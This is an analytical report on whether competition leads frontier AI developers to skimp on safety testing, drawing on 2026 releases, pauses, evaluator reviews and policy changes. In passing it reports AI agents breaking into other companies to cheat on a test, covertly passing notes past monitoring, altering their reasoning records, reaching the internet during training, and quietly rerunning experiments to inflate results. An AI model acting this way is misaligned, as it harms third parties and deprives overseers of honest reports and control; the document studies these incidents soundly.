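The danger that a model will help somebody attack a hospital more closely resembles the case of car inspections. Most of the victims wouldn't be customers, and some customers would prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Patching the model after an attack can't undo the harm, though it can prevent the next attack. The United States has no equivalent of the FDA for AI models, although the MONITOR Act would create something similar. If the comparison holds, competition is most likely to weaken testing for dangers that mainly affect people who aren't customers.

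These comparisons indicate the direction of the effect, but not how much AI developers underspend. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 found no direct studies of how competition affects safety investment in the AI market. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han still described direct evidence on such competition as limited, and their own experiment measured the choices of volunteers. To repeat Hill and Stein's study for AI, researchers would need to know how long each developer had tested each model and how good the tests were. They would also need a group of developers with similar models and no reason to hurry.

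## What frontier AI developers have spent, tested and delayed

AI developers publish long reports on what their safety tests found, but very little about what the tests cost or how long they took. The evidence on underfunding therefore comes from scattered company statements, news reports and outside testers' accounts. Most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Growth and the pressure to release

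OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster. In February 2026, the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It reported annualised revenue of $14 billion at the time and said the figure had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years.

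In September, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. OpenAI won't list before 2027. Both companies also have to stop customers from switching to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years. Jones's guess of $1 billion a year for all AI safety work would be less than a thousandth of the forecast's yearly average.

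Such fast growth can make delay expensive. If a company's annualised revenue triples from $20 billion to $60 billion over a year, it takes in about $36 billion that year. If the same growth came a month later, it would take in about $3 billion less. Postponing a single model should cost much less, because the company keeps selling its older models and doesn't pay for the chips that would have served the extra customers.

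These figures show that developers have a strong motive to hurry, but not that they test too little. Growth also gives developers more to lose if a model fails. In the earlier example, growth shortened testing only if it raised the cost of waiting by a larger proportion than the cost of failure. To find out which has risen faster, we would need to know how many customers a developer loses by releasing a month late, and no developer publishes that.

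### Money, staff and compute for safety

No frontier developer publishes the share of its budget, staff or compute that goes to testing models before release. The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team, which would work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people.

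OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never provided the promised compute and repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's computing capacity grew quickly. Friar put that capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The share would be larger if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

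If these accounts are right, product work took priority over safety research even after a public promise. But the team researched future systems rather than testing models about to be released, so its experience doesn't show whether pre-release tests were too short.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models, whereas its 2023 promise was a share of all the compute OpenAI had. If the monitored work used a tenth of the company's compute, the monitoring would use 2%. OpenAI also said it was moving its research onto more secure systems and giving safety and alignment work priority in the move.

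Gan models a race between three developers and assumes that each spends 5% of its compute on safety research. Without public figures, nobody outside the companies can check whether that is realistic. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret. Training a model not to lie to its users makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could reasonably count the cost as safety spending or as product development.

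### How long the tests take

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some testers of a newer model, o3, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. That could explain some of the change. Automated attackers can try far more prompts in a night than a person can, and a company that has built a set of tests can reuse them on its next model, whereas GPT-4's testers had to invent many of theirs. Automation helps less when a test depends on people, as in Anthropic's trials with biologists and chemists, or when nobody yet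 knows what to look for.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about three weeks to test o3. It wrote that its testing was relatively short and that more effort might have brought out more ability. Short tests therefore limited at least one outside evaluator, although METR's comment doesn't show that it missed anything dangerous.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It released the model less than four weeks later, on September 3. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release during those weeks to strengthen and test its protections. It was still running a new wave of red-teaming on September 1, two days before the release. Testing that late is a good sign only if OpenAI was still willing to postpone the release over a bad result.

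### What outside evaluators can see

A long test is of limited use if it doesn't cover how people use the model. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models inside AI companies often haven't gone through much safety testing and run without internal safeguards. He thought the tests developers publish before a release might not represent how the developers themselves had used the model.

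OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Turning safeguards off is a normal part of testing, but it makes containment more important, and in these cases containment failed.

Outside evaluators have started to look at how companies use AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the danger from AI agents working inside the companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They withheld little that was important to METR's conclusions.

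In August, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against their developer's intentions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

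Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as they improve unless safety work improves too. The review therefore gives reason to worry about the next few years. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has underfunded its tests so far, because nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence, and more money might not have produced a much better report.

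That same month, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

It can still remove confidential details. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other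 AI developers".

METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them. Here competition reduced outside scrutiny without reducing the time or money for tests. Readers also have to trust the evaluators, and Mills notes concerns about their close ties to the industry and the funders they share with it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Most frontier developers have written policies on when they would hold back a dangerous model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies typically include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a procedure for changing the policy.

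Fortune reported that the clause letting OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025. The week before, twelve former OpenAI employees had argued in a court filing that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety.

OpenAI said it would use the clause only after confirming that the risk had really changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of such a response can discourage a rival from breaking away. But the clause can also lead one company to copy another's carelessness, much as the volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment copied a rival's unsafe choices.

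Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people responsible for the company's growth therefore also have the main say over its safety requirements.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in 2023 not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It said instead that it would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

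In race models, one developer's restraint achieves little, so the models predict this kind of reasoning. But the change doesn't prove that Anthropic now tests less. Its new policy also committed it to publishing regular risk reports, which METR could then criticise. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, even though the new policy made a delay easier to avoid.

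A developer can also change what a promise means without withdrawing it. Anthropic has updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. New thresholds can be stricter, looser or just clearer, but a company that sets its own thresholds can change them when they become inconvenient.

In July 2026, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review which found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to one company. A company may drop a promise because it was vague or impractical and go on testing as before, but the changes clearly make it easier to cut back later without breaking a promise.

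### What developers held back in 2026

While these written commitments weakened, developers stopped or postponed work on several important models.

| When in 2026 | What the developer held back | For how long | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Only selected partners got access | Its capabilities had jumped |
| June | Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Staggered, customer by customer | The US government had asked for it |
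| July | Some of OpenAI's training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until August 28 | The break-in, and signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | An agent in training had reached the internet |
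| September | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November | It had done badly in alignment tests |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up sales because of a safety test. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and had described it as state-of-the-art at several kinds of work. But the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. If GPT-6.2 is its replacement, customers waited two to six weeks longer for a new model. At the $100 million a month assumed earlier, that delay would have cost OpenAI $50 million to $150 million.

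Deception and disobedience are also faults that customers would have noticed. A business that gives an AI agent access to its records doesn't want one that ignores instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the model. Its decision is therefore weaker evidence that it would accept the same loss to protect people who don't use its products.

Bad publicity may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The company had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. On the day of the announcement, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this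 kind continues. OpenAI had good reasons to look careful that week, but the model had failed the tests, and a company that cared only about appearances could have quietly released it later.

OpenAI says it stopped some of its research immediately after the July break-in, before Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. His threat therefore can't explain why that first pause began. It may have influenced OpenAI's August announcement of a slowdown, which TechSpot points out came just over a week after the threat.

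Some delays also cost less than they seem to. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September, while Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with employees, OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. When chips are scarce, a company that pauses training may be able to use some of its chips to serve customers.

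*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration requested the staggered release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and approved access customer by customer. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how cautious OpenAI itself is.

By November, OpenAI was describing delay as part of its normal process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that a model must now pass one safety review before employees can use it for ordinary work and another before its public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the release. The company hasn't said how much time these requirements add.

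According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI also said that its pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. This fits the race models, but OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage because it was also arguing for rules that would bind its rivals.

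### What the pauses reveal about earlier spending

The developers stopped when they saw signs of danger. Underfunding is more likely to matter before that point, when dangers can go unnoticed because nobody has spent enough time or money looking for them. OpenAI's two containment failures allow a rough comparison.

Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the July break-in, and that the company's monitoring failed to flag this. OpenAI later said that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it hadn't covered every training run in which a model used tools. After the break-in, it extended the monitoring and accepted the extra compute this required.

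In September, an OpenAI model in training found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. This time the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. It then spent a week and a half investigating and added two more layers of protection. It now has a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

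Extra monitoring therefore seems to have made a large difference within a few months. That suggests OpenAI had been spending too little on it before July, since the same money would probably have been worth spending earlier. This isn't proof, because the two incidents differed and the September one may have been easier to spot. OpenAI also knew more about the danger by September, so its earlier spending may have been reasonable given what it knew at the time, even if it looks too low in hindsight.

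Both incidents happened before release, so safe testing includes spending on containment. A developer that budgets only for the tests themselves will underestimate how much it needs to spend.

### What data would measure underfunding

A direct measure would compare the benefit of one more week of testing with its cost. Suppose testers find 16 serious flaws in the first week, then half as many each week as the week before. Each flaw they missed would do $100 million of harm on average, of which the developer would pay a tenth. A week's delay costs $25 million, both for the developer and for society.

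| Week of testing | Flaws found, on average | Harm avoided | Saving to the developer | Cost of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | $400m | $40m | $25m |
| 4 | 2 | $200m | $20m | $25m |
| 5 | 1 | $100m | $10m | $25m |
| 6 | 0.5 | $50m | $5m | $25m |
| 7 | 0.25 | $25m | $2.5m | $25m |

The developer stops after three weeks, because a fourth would save it only $20 million. Society would want at least six weeks of testing, three more than the developer does, and a seventh would just break even. These figures are invented, but developers have real figures for the second column, because they know when their testers found each flaw. If testers were still finding serious flaws quickly when a company stopped testing, it probably stopped too soon, unless further delay would have been very expensive.

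Two independent teams could also estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

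Delays that a developer didn't choose could also help show whether it had planned enough time for testing. The US government's request gave OpenAI more time with GPT-5.6 before all its customers had access. The original schedule was probably too short if testers found many new and serious flaws in that time, and may have been long enough if they found almost none.

To put a value on the result, researchers would also need to know how much harm similar flaws have caused after release, how much of that harm the developer paid for, and how much profit it lost for each week it delayed release. Much of this information is commercially sensitive, but an outside auditor with access to several companies could collect it and publish only how the benefit of the last week of testing compared with its cost.

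## How competition among AI developers differs from the models

Until someone publishes such comparisons, estimates of underfunding depend heavily on economic models of competition. Economists based many of the assumptions in these models on patent races and ordinary products, which harm nobody until they go on sale. Several of these assumptions don't hold for frontier AI. Some of the differences strengthen the case that developers test too little, while others weaken it.

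### A race without a finish line

In the race models of Loury, Armstrong and colleagues, and Tan, one winner takes a single prize and the race ends. Frontier developers release a new model every few months, and the leader keeps changing.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, another 17 models took the lead and typically held it for about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

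Some of the changes are small enough to be measurement error. Companies also lead for longer than their individual models do, because a developer's new model often overtakes its own previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and the company led for 194 days in a row.

The leading models had close scores on the index in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Fable 5.1 was still better at software engineering. By October 23, Claude Opus 5.5 had matched Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

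Business customers move quickly too. Ramp, which helps American companies manage their spending, counts how many of its customers pay for each developer's AI. In January 2026, 35.9% paid for OpenAI and 19.5% for Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). By April, Anthropic led for the first time, 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

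Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) adds that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI company. But 52% of the businesses that paid for OpenAI or Anthropic paid for both rather than choosing between them. OpenAI's share fell by 3.6 percentage points between January and April, while Anthropic's rose by 14.9, so at most about a quarter of Anthropic's gain matches a loss at OpenAI. Business stealing may be larger than this suggests, because a company that keeps both subscriptions can still move most of its spending from one to the other. The figures also leave out businesses that don't use Ramp.

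Short leads limit how much a developer can lose from a long delay. In a hypothetical example, being in front is worth an extra $50 million a week, and a rival will take the lead on a fixed date.

| Length of delay | Cost if the lead would have lasted a year | Cost if it would have lasted seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $200m | $200m |
| 7 weeks | $350m | $350m |
| 12 weeks | $600m | $350m |

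After seven weeks, the developer has no lead left to lose, so further testing loses it only the ordinary sales of a model that isn't the best. But a short lead doesn't reduce the pressure on a developer choosing between two and six weeks of testing, because the four extra weeks would still come out of its lead.

A developer that fails to take the lead once can also take it later, which isn't possible in a race for a single prize. Models with a single prize therefore probably exaggerate how much a developer gains by cutting its tests. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is closer to the real market in this respect, because the firms in its model earn profits continuously and can catch up after falling behind.

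### How long an early release pays

A lead can be short and still leave something behind, such as the first-mover advantage in Choi and colleagues' model.

Customer data and switching costs are two possible sources of this advantage. Choi and colleagues note that users' questions and corrections are most helpful for unusual requests, and become more valuable as developers run short of good new text for training. Personal AI agents could make switching harder, because they learn their owners' preferences and habits, and a new agent would have to learn these from scratch.

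So far, these forces haven't been strong enough to keep business customers from switching. Ramp describes switching costs as low, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though OpenAI had the first popular chatbot. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' flaws, a race was possible only if the first mover kept more than about 71% of the market. Such a large and lasting advantage is hard to reconcile with Ramp's figures. It could become more plausible if businesses hand more of their work to agents that have detailed information about them.

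A developer might gain a lasting advantage by using AI to do AI research. If a better model helps the developer build the next one sooner, a small lead could grow.

A METR team that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, from August to October 2026, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

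Models are much worse at carrying out a research project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 still couldn't match the human method, though they had probably seen it during their own training.

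The test covered a single discovery, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast. But METR also found weaknesses in models' research judgement. When it asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These results are consistent with the estimate of a doubled pace, because AI can save researchers a lot of time on coding and experiments while people still choose what to work on.

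Faster research doesn't necessarily widen a lead. Suppose one developer is ahead of another by three months' work at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace of both, the follower can cover that distance in six weeks. If AI doubles the leader's pace but makes the follower only 1.8 times as fast, the lead grows by a fifth of a month's work each month and reaches 5.4 months' work after a year. The lasting advantage comes from having better AI tools than the other developer, and rivals with similar models should have similar tools.

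A developer's researchers can use a new model in their work before its release, while the safety team is still testing it. AI-assisted research therefore gives a developer little direct reason to shorten its pre-release tests, except that it needs sales revenue to pay for more research. It gives a stronger reason to let employees use a model before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

### Danger before the release date

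Choi and colleagues assume that a model can't harm anyone until the firm puts it on sale. If so, a test just before release is early enough to prevent any harm.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 show that it can come too late. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a test, and that they also breached a second company. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies.

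It can also be hard to find out afterwards what happened. Sam Manning of GovAI said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable."

A company's internal models are often its most capable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimated acceleration of Anthropic's progress rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times when its recent internal models are included. Employees also use these models heavily. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled roughly every month.

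Suppose a new model has a flaw that carries a 1% chance each month of causing serious harm inside the company. If testers find the flaw in the fourth month of internal use, just before release, there is about a 4% chance that the harm has already happened. Finding it before employees started using the model would have avoided nearly all of that risk. A longer test before release doesn't reduce this risk unless the company stops using the model during the test.

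Developers also have weaker incentives to manage risks before release. Customers can't compare how carefully developers contain unreleased AI models, so a developer can't charge more for containing them well. Using a model before release speeds up research immediately, while outsiders may bear much of the harm. Developers are therefore more likely to underfund safety than in economic models where all risk begins at release. Most of the additional money would need to go to early tests, secure computers and monitoring.

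### One budget for safety and speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every unit of safety slows a team down by the same amount. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, developers similarly divide a fixed stock of resources between safety and speed.

Some safety work makes a model more useful, however. In Epoch AI's research test, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol didn't mention its reruns. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces its value. Training a model to report its results honestly would make it safer and save the developer's researchers time.

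A developer that wants faster research therefore has a selfish reason to pay for this kind of safety work, but less reason to pay for work that only prevents misuse. A filter that stops a customer from designing a weapon doesn't make the AI model better at anything else, and it may annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. Theoretical models with a strict trade-off fit misuse prevention much better, so they exaggerate underfunding mainly for faults that customers and researchers would notice.

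Budgets aren't fixed either. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in July to September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year, and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic spent 5% of that $40 billion on safety, the share Gan assumes, the total would be $2 billion a year, twice Jones's 2025 guess for safety spending worldwide.

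Rapid growth lets developers spend more on safety without cutting anything else, but it doesn't ensure that safety keeps its share of the budget. Gan's model assumes that compute doubles every six months, and the developers in it still race. A company can also buy chips faster than it can train specialists in virology or alignment.

The assumption of a fixed budget is more accurate over a few weeks. A developer deciding in September whether to run another round of tests can't use chips that will arrive in March. It has to take compute from customers or from the next model, so the conflict between safety and speed is strongest just before a release.

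### Founders, owners and the profit motive

In most of the competition models, firms care only about profit. Some frontier developers say they exist for another purpose and have set up their companies accordingly.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In 2023 it announced that an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would gain the power to elect most of its board. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company.

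Even a little concern for other people could lead a firm to test for much longer, because so much of the harm from a disaster would fall on outsiders. In the first example, a failure would cost the firm $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion, and a firm that cared only about profit would test for 1.8 months. A firm that counted each dollar of harm to others as ten cents of its own losses would act as though a failure cost it $9.5 billion. It would test for 3.1 months, reducing the remaining chance of failure from 4% to about 2%.

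Concern for others would also help rivals slow down together, as Fudenberg and Koh mention in a footnote. In the earlier example of their model, two firms faced a hazard of 0.05. Racing was worth 6.7 to each firm and pacing was worth 5, so both preferred to race. If each firm also counted harm to the public equal to 12 times its current profit per period, racing would be worth slightly less than pacing.

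It is uncertain whether these ownership structures have such an effect under pressure. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The board cited a lack of candour, not safety testing, so the episode didn't directly test its power to delay a model. But it showed that a board with full legal control of a company can be unable to exercise that control.

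Selling shares to the public may add to the pressure to grow. Anthropic recently did so, according to Newsroom America. Axios notes that investors closely watch how many businesses use a developer's AI, and this attention rewards growth. A public benefit corporation is allowed to put safety ahead of growth, but its shareholders can still sell if it does, and a falling share price makes raising money for chips more expensive.

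Good intentions can also make a developer hurry. Tan's "saviour premium", the extra reason to go first when rivals seem less careful, is strongest for leaders who sincerely care about the danger. A company with a mission is therefore somewhat less likely to underfund safety testing if the mission makes it consider the harm it might do, but more likely to do so if the mission mostly convinces it that it has to win.

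### Governments as part of the race

The basic race models leave governments out or include them only to set a rule at the start. In 2026, the US government began to affect individual AI releases.

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a presidential order in June called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic returned them to the market on July 1.

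A developer that might have to withdraw a model has another reason to find problems before release. At the $100 million a month assumed earlier, 19 days off the market would cost about $63 million, and customers might not come back. If a developer has to wait 30 days while the government has early access, it can also test during that time without delaying the release further. In the first example, a firm whose growth had doubled its delay cost tested for only 0.4 months. A compulsory 30-day wait would let it test for a full month at no extra cost.

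This benefit is limited. A firm that knows about the wait in advance may stop work earlier to keep its release date, as in Qi's model. Thirty days before release is also too late to catch problems that arise while employees are using the model. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from other countries and don't set a standard for safety tests, so a developer might satisfy officials without testing more.

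Rivalry with China discourages delaying the release of models. Epoch AI calculates that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a seven-month lead would allow two 90-day waits like those in Amodei's proposed law, but not a third. A government determined to stay ahead may therefore be reluctant to enforce such a rule for long.

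The commercial threat from China is smaller than the political one. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The United States has also received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. These advantages give American developers some room to test for longer, unless their lead depends on releasing models at the present speed. How much slower American progress would also slow China depends partly on what Chinese developers learn from American models.

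Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China as well as between firms. If so, each country would have to see what the other was building to slow down safely. This is harder for governments than for two companies that have both invited in the same evaluators.

The table compares the models' assumptions with the evidence. The last column shows whether each difference makes underfunding more or less likely than the models imply.

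| Assumption | Evidence from frontier AI | Effect on underfunding |
|---|---|---|
| One developer wins a single prize | A model typically leads for about seven weeks, and half of the businesses that pay for OpenAI or Anthropic pay for both | Less likely |
| Being first pays lastingly | Business customers switch easily, but AI-assisted research might make a lead last | Less likely before release, more likely before internal use |
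| Risk begins at release | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies during tests | More likely |
| Safety and speed share a fixed budget | Honest models are more useful, and compute budgets grow three- or fourfold a year | Less likely for faults that users notice, little change for misuse |
| Firms care only about profit | Some developers have a public mission, but they also need investors and may think they must win | Uncertain, perhaps slightly less likely |
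| Governments stay outside the race | The US government can see models early and has forced a withdrawal, but it also wants to stay ahead of China | Uncertain: early access makes it less likely, rivalry with China more likely |

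## What passes from one AI developer to another

Growth models mostly include one spillover, useful knowledge, and economists have measured its value in other industries. At least four things spill over between frontier developers, and each affects testing differently: knowledge that makes AI models more capable, knowledge that makes them safer, the harm from a disaster, and the blame for it.

### Capability knowledge and distillation

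A developer's discoveries reach its rivals when researchers publish papers or change jobs, and when a company releases an open-weight model that anyone can study. A rival can also learn from a model with secret weights by asking it questions. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example of training one model on another's answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The expensive model has to answer a hard question only once, because the developer can reuse the answer. But a model trained this way can't acquire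 all of a leading model's abilities, and its developer still needs advanced chips.

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through resellers that hid who was asking. For example, Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say that these campaigns broke the American companies' terms of use and saved the Chinese companies a great deal of time and money.

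China rejects the accusation. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry accused the United States of a double standard and threatened to retaliate if it acted against Chinese companies. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials had said at talks in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but had made no firm commitments.

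Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. The advisory can't settle this disagreement, because a list of the models a company copied from doesn't show how good its own model would have been without the copying.

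### How far behind open-weight models are

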